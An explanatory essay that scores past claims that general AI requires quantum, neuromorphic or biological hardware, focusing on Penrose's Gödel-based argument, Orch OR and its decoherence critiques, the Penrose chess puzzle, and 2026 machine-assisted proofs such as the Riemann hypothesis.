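# The track record of claims that general AI needs exotic hardware

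## What the claims say and how they can be scored

General AI, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do. For decades, some physicists, philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have argued that ordinary digital computers cannot achieve it, and that it requires quantum effects, chips that work like nerve cells, a detailed copy of a brain, or living tissue. Others have made the weaker claim that ordinary computers could achieve it in principle but would be too slow or use too much power. Many of these arguments were made before any computer could hold a conversation.

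Computers now do much more than converse. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had found all the steps valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Eleven weeks earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a model that works directly inside other software. The company's examples include laying out a printed circuit board, drafting a tax return from a wage statement, and building a 3D game while booking a tennis court (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*,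 2026).

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) at a site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as the company's Grace Blackwell systems in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). When Anthropic (2026) announced a supply deal with Google and Broadcom, it wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Nvidia's GPUs. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. All of these are silicon chips that compute with discrete bits.

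### What the chips do

Claude and Astra are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Software first turns the input text into lists of numbers. The chip then multiplies each list by a grid of weights to produce a new list, and repeats this with different grids through many layers. The last list contains a score for every possible next fragment of text.

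The multiplication is school arithmetic. If the list is (1, 2, 3) and the first column of the grid is (4, 0, −1), the chip multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results: 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. This is the first number of the new list, and the next column gives the second. Doing this for many lists at once is matrix multiplication. A layer that takes in 10,000 numbers and puts out 10,000 needs 100 million multiplications for each fragment of text, and a large model has many layers. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic to work out how much to change each weight so that the next prediction is slightly less wrong.

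Each of those sums can be computed independently of the others in its layer. A GPU computes many of them at once with thousands of small arithmetic units, a design that engineers first developed for computer graphics, where the colour of one pixel seldom depends on the colour of the next. A TPU has large grids of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so it uses memory less often. Both kinds of chip store each number in a fixed count of bits, often 16 or fewer. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, so the chip rounds any number that falls between them.

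Such chips are specialised, and would be a poor choice for running an office computer, but they are not exotic. Given enough memory and time, a laptop's processor can perform the same multiplications on the same bits and get the same answers, apart from small differences in rounding. "Ordinary" here refers to the kind of operation, not price or scale, so a hundred thousand GPUs still count as ordinary digital hardware.

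Exotic hardware is whatever lies outside that class. A quantum computer works with superposed and entangled states and is much faster than a digital machine, but only on some problems. A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, usually by passing brief spikes and keeping memory beside the processing. Living tissue is a third candidate. Whole-brain emulation is software that copies a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. It might well run on digital chips, but it belongs with the others because people who call it necessary are claiming that general AI requires something the builders of Claude and Astra never needed to make.

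One could object that digital chips won because they were already available. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) draws on the early history of computing to argue that such lotteries delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it harder to pursue ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current systems. Deep learning took off when researchers ran it on GPUs, and chips tuned for transformers, the network design behind most language models, may now be holding back alternatives such as models that generate text by diffusion.

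Hooker's argument is a good reason not to treat the success of GPUs as evidence that brain-like or quantum machines are inferior, since those machines may have had too little money and too few programmers. It doesn't defend the claim that digital chips could not do the job at all, because GPUs did the job even if they had those advantages.

### How much a claim commits its author to

People who say that AI "needs" some exotic machine may mean that general AI would be impossible without it, impractical without it, or only better with it, for example because it would be cheaper or use less electricity. The first two are requirement claims. The third is an engineering judgement, and no result on GPUs can show it to be false, since a better machine may always come later.

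Writers often shift between the three. A 2022 column in The Next Web is typical. It proposed that brains may be quantum systems, inferred that real intelligence "would struggle to emerge from a classical, binary system", and suggested that AI researchers might look to quantum computing "for cues". The premise is about physics, "struggle" suggests impracticality, and the suggestion to look for cues makes no definite claim. The column also asked for an intelligence distinguishable from "the prestidigitation of clever programming", which a determined reader could use to disqualify any digital success.

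### Impossible and merely slow

The distinction between an impossible computation and an impractical one comes from mathematics developed in the 1930s. Mathematicians called a procedure effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out with pencil and paper by a person who follows the instructions without any insight. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules, and argued that it could carry out every effective procedure. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a different definition of what effective procedures can compute, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

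The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture everything an effective procedure can compute. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "effective" is an informal notion. Turing also showed that one of the machines is universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) calls the universal machine "a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern electronic digital computer". So given enough memory, a laptop, a GPU and a TPU can all compute the same things and differ only in speed.

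Some tasks are impossible for any program. Programs can be listed in order, so there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no program that can print their digits. A more practical example comes from David Hilbert, who had hoped for a procedure that could decide whether any given formula of first-order logic, a basic system of logic, is provable. Church and Turing showed that no such procedure exists. A task is non-computable if no step-by-step procedure can do it, so a faster chip would not help.

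The truth-table test, by contrast, always works. It decides whether a formula of the simpler propositional logic is true in every case by trying every combination of true and false for the formula's variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so the test is impractical for long formulas. Ten variables give 1,024 rows. A hundred give about 10^30, which would take a machine checking a billion billion rows a second some 40,000 years. The problem is computable but, by this method, out of reach. Quantum computers could likewise solve certain problems faster, but they don't add any new class of computable functions, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though the time needed may grow exponentially.

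An author who says that general AI is impossible on digital hardware usually needs the stronger notion that something in human thought is non-computable, as Roger Penrose has argued from the ability of mathematicians to see that certain statements are true. The Church-Turing thesis does not rule this out, because it concerns what a clerk can work out by rote and does not cover whether brains, or physical systems in general, do only computable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis warns that several later claims bearing its name are "at best very distant relatives" of the original, and an earlier version singled out the philosophy of mind as a place where people misunderstand it. Penrose therefore contradicts no theorem, and anyone who cites Church and Turing as proof that a computer can imitate a brain has added an assumption about physics.

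Claims of impracticality depend on how many operations the task takes and how many a machine can perform per second at an affordable cost. Machine speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Both quantities change as engineers build faster chips and programmers find more efficient methods, so a claim can be right when its author makes it and wrong fifteen years later. The author also has to guess how many operations intelligence takes, and for most of the period the only working example to guess from was the brain.

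### Performance and consciousness

Some requirement claims are also about different things than others. Some concern what a system can do, such as prove theorems, run a business or learn a trade, while others concern whether it has any experience or understanding. John Searle's argument that a program lacks the causal powers of a brain is mainly of the second sort, so a machine that matched people at every task would not refute it.

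The research group AI Impacts made the same distinction when it collected published arguments that existing methods would not lead to human-level AI. Its *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* leaves out arguments that AI might perform at a human level but lack some inner feature. The group follows the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that systems with apparently human-level outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. Leaving out these arguments is sensible for forecasting, but whether machines are conscious is still a real question, and someone who cares about their moral standing might think it more important than how well they perform.

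Most of the arguments on the AI Impacts list are not about hardware. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in 2018 that it needs too much data and handles abstract rules badly. Others pointed to weak causal reasoning or a lack of common sense. If these critics are right, new software on the same chips could fix the problem, so their record is separate from that of people who called for different hardware.

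### Four verdicts

With the strength and the target of a claim settled, four verdicts cover the cases.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Ordinary digital hardware has done what the author said it could not do, or has passed a limit that the author set. |
| Overtaken by events | The author's date has passed, or AI got to the goal by a route that the author dismissed or ignored, but the wording is too loose for a flat refutation. |
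| Still open | No ordinary machine has clearly done the thing, or informed people disagree on whether one has, and some future result could settle it. |
| Untestable by behaviour | Nothing that a machine does could count against the claim. |

Arguments tend to combine a thesis about physics with a prediction about machines, and sometimes a date, so each part needs its own score. A single success on digital chips can refute a claim of impossibility, but no number of failures can prove it, since the next system may succeed. If the promoters of an exotic machine miss their own deadline, that counts against their forecast but does not show that general AI can do without the machine.

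The fairest standard is the author's definition at the time of writing. Defenders often refine a claim after the event, sometimes for good reasons. The refined claim is also worth considering, but it should be dated from when it was refined.

### Whether general AI has arrived

The largest obstacle to scoring these claims is disagreement over whether general AI already exists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted Astra's release with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, posted that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year. On an earnings call in August, he had described the milestone as senseless. Several Australian specialists rejected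 OpenAI's phrase in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fox Business reports that Nvidia defines it as a system that scores in the top tier on professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields, which is far easier to achieve. AI Impacts took a far harder definition from a 2016 survey of researchers, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the organisations offering them.

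Test results do not settle the question either. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra's published scores with tests proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no generally accepted empirical test exists, and notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 57.9% on one of command-line work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisers caution that even a perfect score would not by itself prove AGI. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a different standard, under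 which a system must complete at least eight of ten very different tasks.

The society's report also distinguishes what one system can do from what several can do between them. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, published the same month, came from an internal model stronger than Astra, so it is not evidence that Astra is general. The distinction matters only for claims about generality, which a single system has to show. Any digital system that produces such a proof is a counterexample to the claim that no digital computer ever could.

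Researchers who coined or popularised the idea of general AI also disagree about whether it has been achieved. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models, which could attempt almost any task, even if they did it poorly. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, answered that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found it faster than himself but without a creative spark. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, digital chips reached general AI some years ago, refuting every claim that they could not, but by Bach's or Goertzel's standard those claims are still open.

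Most authors, however, predicted more than that AGI would not arrive. They named things that digital machines would never do, limits that chips would hit, or years by which some other machine would be necessary. Anyone can check those predictions against the record without first agreeing on what AGI is. Suppose a writer predicted that no digital computer would find a proof that had defeated mathematicians for a century. That prediction has failed, even if the writer's broader claim about general AI is unresolved. The writer may reply that the computer did not really understand its proof. That could be true, but the original prediction was only about performance.

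## Roger Penrose and non-computable physics in the brain

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes, has made the best-known argument that no digital computer could think as people do. He set it out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He infers from a theorem of logic that people understand mathematics in a way no program can reproduce. Because the brain is physical, he concludes that it must use some physical process no program can simulate. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, have also proposed what that process is and where in the brain it happens.

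Penrose's claim is one of strict impossibility. It also covers standard quantum computers, since Grabowska and Gunia argue in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (2024) that these cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

Kurt Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules explicit enough for a machine to check whether a proof follows them. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove. Logicians call this statement the system's Gödel sentence.

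Penrose prefers a version of the argument that uses programs. Some programs never stop, such as one that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Suppose someone claims that a single program, A, contains every method mathematicians use to establish that a program never stops. A takes two numbers, one identifying a program and the other giving its input, and stops only when it has concluded that the program never stops on that input. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that this conclusion is never wrong.

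If A is given the same number n twice, it checks whether program n runs forever on input n. Doing this for any n is itself a program with one input, so it has its own number, k. When program k runs on input k, A is therefore checking the very computation it is carrying out. If that computation halted, A would have wrongly established that it never halts. Since A is sound, the computation never halts, but A can never establish this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can establish it by following these steps.

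In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind, because a mind can see the truth of a statement, called the machine's Gödel sentence, that the machine can't prove. The usual objection is that a person can see that this sentence is true only after establishing that the machine is consistent, which may be impossible for a machine as complicated as a brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists several other objections, including one based on the "Whiteley sentence": "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody infers that his mind is inferior to theirs.

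In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) recalled that he learned Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, and that it turned him away from a view close to what people now call strong AI. He concludes, more carefully than Lucas, that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Someone who believes that the mind is a program can still reply that the program might be unsound, or that it might be sound without our being able to know it. In much of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tries to rule out both possibilities.

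In a talk at a United Nations conference on AI, transcribed in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018), Penrose gave a popular illustration that matches a result Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. To build the sequence, one writes a whole number in powers of 2, including the exponents, then changes every 2 into a 3 and subtracts 1, then changes every 3 into a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it climbs through 26, 41 and 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach zero has more than 100 million digits. Every such sequence eventually reaches zero. No computer could work through all the steps from 4, and ordinary mathematical induction cannot prove the general result, but a person can understand why it holds.

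Penrose took Goodstein's theorem, which the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove, as a sign that no set of rules can capture understanding. But the standard axioms of set theory do prove it, so a program that worked through set-theoretic proofs one by one would eventually reach it. The example shows only that one system fails, and Penrose needs the full Gödel argument to show that all of them do.

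### Can we know that our reasoning is sound?

If some program does capture human reasoning, it need not look like a list of axioms. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) observed in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that it might be a huge system that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. He gave connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's language models, as an example of systems that do not break down into axioms and rules of inference. People whose reasoning ran on such a program could not tell by inspecting it that it never errs. Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect this limit in any sound reasoner, so it is not an argument against AI.

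*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which Chalmers thought most commentators had missed. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians, and call this supposition "I am F". A mathematician could then reason as follows. If I am F, then F is sound, because my methods of proof are sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′, the system formed by adding "I am F" to F, is also sound. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived that sentence using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F or any other formal system.

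Chalmers, developing a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, replied that the contradiction appears even without any mention of F. Suppose a reasoner, computational or not, can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and notice what it believes, and is certain that it never believes a contradiction. Gödel's technique yields a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it does not believe G and, by noticing its own belief, also that it does. Since it is certain that it never believes a contradiction, it concludes that it does not believe G. But that is what G states, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself. The contradiction therefore comes from the reasoner's certainty about its own soundness, and Penrose was wrong to blame the supposition that the reasoner is a machine.

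Penrose answered that the mathematicians in his argument certify only statements of the form "this program never halts", which he calls P-sentences. "I do not believe G" is not generally of that form, so the paradox cannot arise. He described an imaginary oracle that affirms a P-sentence exactly when it is true, and noted that the oracle could trust itself without inconsistency.

The oracle shows that self-trust can be consistent, but it is non-computable by construction. The restriction doesn't help a program. Whether a program will ever affirm a given sentence is a question about halting, so "this program never affirms G" is a P-sentence, and the paradox returns. Both sides can therefore agree that a consistent program cannot be certain of its own soundness, but they disagree about people. Penrose thinks it is obvious that mathematicians trust their methods and are right to do so. Chalmers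 thinks people may be sound without being able to know it beyond doubt, which would put them in the same position as the program.

Even expert mathematicians can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose responds that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians could perceive in principle, given enough time and care. He grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, but he asks how computational beings could come so close to a non-computational ideal. A program might come close as mathematicians do, by making mistakes and correcting them.

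Some people suggest that humans run on an algorithm too complicated to know. Penrose replies that such an algorithm must have come from somewhere. Natural selection did not reward our ancestors for advanced mathematics, so he thinks it more likely favoured a general, non-computational capacity to understand. If engineers built the algorithm instead, he argues, they would know the procedure that produced it, even if it involved neural networks and random inputs, and could apply Gödel's reasoning to that procedure. In his first reply, Penrose assumes that a general capacity to understand cannot be computational, which is the claim in dispute. His second reply again works only if someone knows that whatever the procedure produces will be sound.

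The philosopher John Burgess, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Orchestrated objective reduction*, wrote that the consensus among professional logicians was that Penrose's argument is fallacious, though they disagreed about where the fallacy lies. Gödel concluded only that either the mind cannot be mechanised or there are mathematical questions that no human proof could settle. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system strong enough to express Penrose's newer argument and found that Gödel's either-or statement is provable in it, but Penrose needs the first half on its own, that the mind cannot be mechanised.

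### From logic to microtubules

If Penrose is right about mathematicians, at least one law of physics that matters in the brain must be non-computable. Otherwise, a large enough computer could simulate a mathematician's brain and produce the same theorems. In the 2018 talk, Penrose explained how he looked for such a law. Computers can handle general relativity, and have calculated the gravitational waves from colliding black holes very precisely. They can also solve the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states evolve. But that equation allows a particle to be in two places at once, which physicists call a superposition, while a measurement always finds it in one place. Textbook quantum mechanics adds a separate rule for measurements, which makes their outcomes random. Penrose saw this as the gap in known physics where something non-computable could fit.

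He proposes that superpositions collapse by themselves, without an observer, because of gravity. He calls this objective reduction. An object in two places at once implies two slightly different shapes of space and time, and the greater the difference, the sooner nature settles on one of them. The expected lifetime of the superposition is

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an electron E_G is so small that the superposition could last almost indefinitely. For a cat it is large enough for collapse to be effectively instant.

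Hameroff suggested that the brain might use this in microtubules, hollow cylinders that form part of the internal scaffolding of cells, including neurons. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can take different shapes. In the theory that he and Penrose call orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, many tubulins enter a shared superposition of shapes, compute together as a quantum system, and collapse after time τ. The theory holds that each collapse is a moment of consciousness and that its outcome influences how neurons behave. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give a lifetime of 500 milliseconds for a superposition of a billion tubulins, which would involve about a thousand neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part.

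The formula predicts when a collapse will happen but not its outcome. The non-computable step has to be in the choice of outcome, and Penrose has no equations for that. In 1996 he acknowledged that the theory he needed "has yet to be discovered". In 2018 he said he thought the choice was probably "something extremely subtle" and not just random. So even a perfect confirmation of the collapse time would not prove the link to Gödel's theorem.

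Most physicists had the more immediate objection that the brain is warm and wet. Particles that bump into an object in superposition carry away information about where it is. This process, called decoherence, destroys the superposition long before gravity could. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999, published in Physical Review E in 2000), Tegmark calculated how fast it happens. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. A neuron both firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides at once. The particles that collide with them have a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision with any one of the ions is enough to reveal which side it is on and end the superposition. Tegmark found that the superposition would last about 10^−20 seconds. For an excitation moving along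 a microtubule, he got about 10^−13 seconds. Cognitive processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

Hagan and colleagues replied in 2002. They agreed that neurons were unlikely to be in superposition, but said that Orch OR had never required it. They objected that Tegmark's microtubule calculation used a different model, in which the parts of the superposition are 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR the separation is about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. They then argued that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin could shield the microtubules and extend the time to between 10^−2 and 10^−1 seconds. They also objected that Tegmark's formula gave shorter times at lower temperatures, the reverse of what experiments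 show. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper, found a mistake in Hagan and colleagues' own treatment of temperature.

Even if one accepts the corrected times, gravity would take half a second to collapse a superposition of a billion tubulins, far longer than 10^−4 seconds. Larger superpositions collapse sooner, and if E_G grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, collapse within 10^−4 seconds would require about five trillion of them, or five million neurons on the same assumptions. But a larger superposition generally decoheres faster too, because it contains more charge that can interact with its surroundings. The theory therefore depends on the shielding, which the 2002 paper proposed without reporting any observation of it.

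Experiments since 2022 have found interesting behaviour in microtubules, but not the behaviour that Orch OR needs. Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported in 2023 that energy from absorbed light travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, and that two anaesthetics reduce the distance. The excitations last for nanoseconds. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that they took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, as Hameroff has long maintained, but a classical mechanism could explain the result. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues assessed Orch OR using results from an underground search in Italy for the faint radiation that some models of gravitational collapse predict. The search had found none, and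 they judged Orch OR highly implausible if it relies on the simplest such model. Penrose's own version does not require the radiation. None of these experiments detected a superposition that lasted for milliseconds or tested whether collapse is non-computable.

### What a computer should be unable to do

Penrose's theory has consequences that anyone can check on a computer, whatever happens in microtubules. His *Shadows of the Mind* distinguishes four positions on thinking and computation, which Chalmers reproduces.

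| Position | What it holds | Could a digital machine behave just like a person? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation produces awareness. | Yes |
| B | A computer could simulate anything the brain does, but the simulation would not by itself produce awareness. | Yes |
| C | The physical action that produces awareness cannot even be simulated properly by a computer. | No |
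| D | No physical, computational or other scientific account can explain awareness. | Leaves the question open |

Penrose holds the view he calls C, that no computer can imitate a person perfectly, because a computer that lacks understanding will sooner or later behave differently from someone who has it. John Searle's view is a form of what Penrose calls B, which allows a perfect imitation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that whether a mathematician is computable would have no observable effects. Penrose called this claim "a very strange one" and wrote that, under sensitive enough questioning, a computer without genuine understanding will in most cases "eventually be found out". He also said he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding dialogue he had written for a fictional robot in *Shadows of the Mind*. In Times Higher Education's *The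 ascendancy of man*, he told an interviewer that it was "simply wrong" to claim that neural networks, if trained long enough, would develop qualities that look like human understanding.

The prediction about dialogue has failed, since chatbots on digital chips now talk fluently about almost anything. The prediction about neural networks has failed too, if "look like" is read literally. The prediction that questioners will eventually expose the machine is harder to judge, because Penrose set no limit on how long or how hard they may try. But his reasons for it now look weak. He argued against a machine that stores answers to every question its programmer can foresee, and showed that the number of answers would explode. Language models instead compute each reply from learned weights, so they can answer questions that nobody foresaw.

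### The chess puzzle

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a more specific test, a chess position it said was designed to defeat a computer but be solvable by people. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on the light squares, as long as it never captures a rook or gives up the blocking pawn. According to the institute, an average player should see this, while a computer would get lost among the possible bishop moves. Doggers's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* repeats Penrose's remark to The Telegraph that people can do some things with their minds that are beyond the best supercomputers, and that nobody knows why.

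Chess engines did misjudge the position. They score a game in units of one pawn, and Stockfish 8 put Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. In ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), Frederic Friedel reported that the old engine Fritz 13 put Black's lead at 31.72 and Houdini 5 put it at 24.91. But Friedel noted that a wrong score need not lead to a wrong move. He expected an engine playing White to hold the draw easily, and one playing Black to shuffle its bishops until the game neared fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, when the rules end it. When he removed two of the bishops, Fritz 13 recognised the draw within seconds. He had not tested whether older engines would capture a rook offered as bait. At the 2018 conference Penrose said that Fritz had made "a stupid mistake" and lost in a position he had composed.

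Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested chess programs on 53 positions in *Diversifying AI* (2023), including this one, another by Penrose, variations on both, and other blocked positions. A program solved a position if its estimate of the result was close enough to the correct one. With 20 minutes a move, Stockfish 15 solved 56.6% of them and Crystal, a version of Stockfish adapted for such puzzles, solved 58.5%. AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself, solved 45.3% when fully trained and 3.6% with much less training.

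The team then let the weaker version start some of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the answers. Its score rose to 96.2%, and then to 100% after further changes, including practice from positions in which the fifty-move count had already begun. Some of the improvement came from familiarity with the test positions. In a fairer trial, the program practised on 36 of the positions and solved 88.2% of the other 17, many of which were variations on ones it had seen. When the researchers held back one of Penrose's positions and all its variations from practice, the program solved only 11.8% of them.

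Penrose had found a real weakness. In 2023 AlphaZero mostly couldn't go from understanding one blocked position to recognising another, as most people can. But he had offered the puzzle as a clue to something beyond computation, and a program on ordinary chips learned to solve it from practice alone. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that there was "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in these positions, only the familiar difficulties of exploring enough possibilities and generalising to unfamiliar cases.

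### Proofs found by machines

Penrose's argument is about mathematics, and chess was a side issue for him. The test in mathematics came in 2026. In April, Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that specialists had always begun by translating the problem into the language of probability. The model worked in the problem's original terms, and its solution implicitly revealed a new link between numbers and probability. A program then translated the proof into Lean and certified it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Castelvecchi that a year earlier people had thought there might be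 "some fundamental obstruction" that would keep language models from going beyond their training data.

Larger results followed. In May an OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry, using ideas from algebraic number theory. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published in August, also mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came three months later.

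The Riemann hypothesis is an especially good test of Penrose's argument. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about where the zeta function equals zero, and whether it is true determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It also has an elementary form. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n, the sum of n's divisors is at most H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, just under the limit of about 28.3.

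The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain simple program never halts. The program tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts if it finds a number that fails the test. This makes the hypothesis a P-sentence, the only kind of statement that Penrose's argument needs mathematicians to judge. Running the program could never prove the hypothesis, because there is always another number to check. Someone has to find a reason that covers every number, which is what Penrose says understanding is for. Mathematicians had looked for such a reason for over 160 years.

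The proof shows that a digital computer can contribute something essential to an argument of this depth. It does not show that a computer could have found the argument alone, since Alpöge worked with the model throughout. A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding and Claude the labour. Penrose described such a partnership in 2018 and called it an optimistic view. In his description, a person sees what a program is missing, turns that insight into an algorithm and adds it to the program, and can keep doing so indefinitely. That description does not fit the Erdős problem, where the person had no expertise to supply and the program took an approach the experts had not tried.

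The proofs do not address the logical core of the argument. Lean is a formal system with fixed rules, so anything it certifies is provable within those rules. Like any other such system, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, assuming it is consistent. If Penrose is right that people can always go one step further, then for any given machine there are truths that mathematicians can establish and it cannot. But a program can also take that step, by adding the old system's Gödel sentence as a new axiom. It is hard to know how far one can safely repeat this, and Chalmers suspects that people reach their limit there too. Almost all published mathematics lies well within what the standard axioms of set theory can prove, where Gödel's theorem gives people no advantage over a machine.

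That narrows what a defender can claim. One reply is that machines solve problems but do not create the concepts in which mathematicians pose them. The Schneier on Security essay partly supports this. It divides AI's results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and says that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework. However, the essay predates the Riemann proof, and it predicts that AI will develop such frameworks too, probably sooner rather than later. It treats the gap as a temporary limitation of current models, whereas Penrose's theory requires the gap to be permanent.

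Another reply says the non-computable element lies in the ability to keep having insights, not in any particular insight, since every insight can be turned into rules once someone has had it. The blogger ejhong published a version of this defence, written by Claude Opus at ejhong's request, in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*. The defence is consistent with everything that has happened, but it would also be consistent with a machine that proved every theorem mathematicians care about, because each proof would count as one more finished insight. This version of the claim therefore can't be tested by behaviour, whereas Penrose's original position could.

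Others have applied the argument to the universe instead of the mind. *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument"* argues that physical reality contains truths no algorithm could derive, so no purely algorithmic theory of everything could be both complete and consistent. If so, there would be non-computable facts for a brain to exploit, but it would not follow that brains do exploit them, or that doing mathematics requires it.

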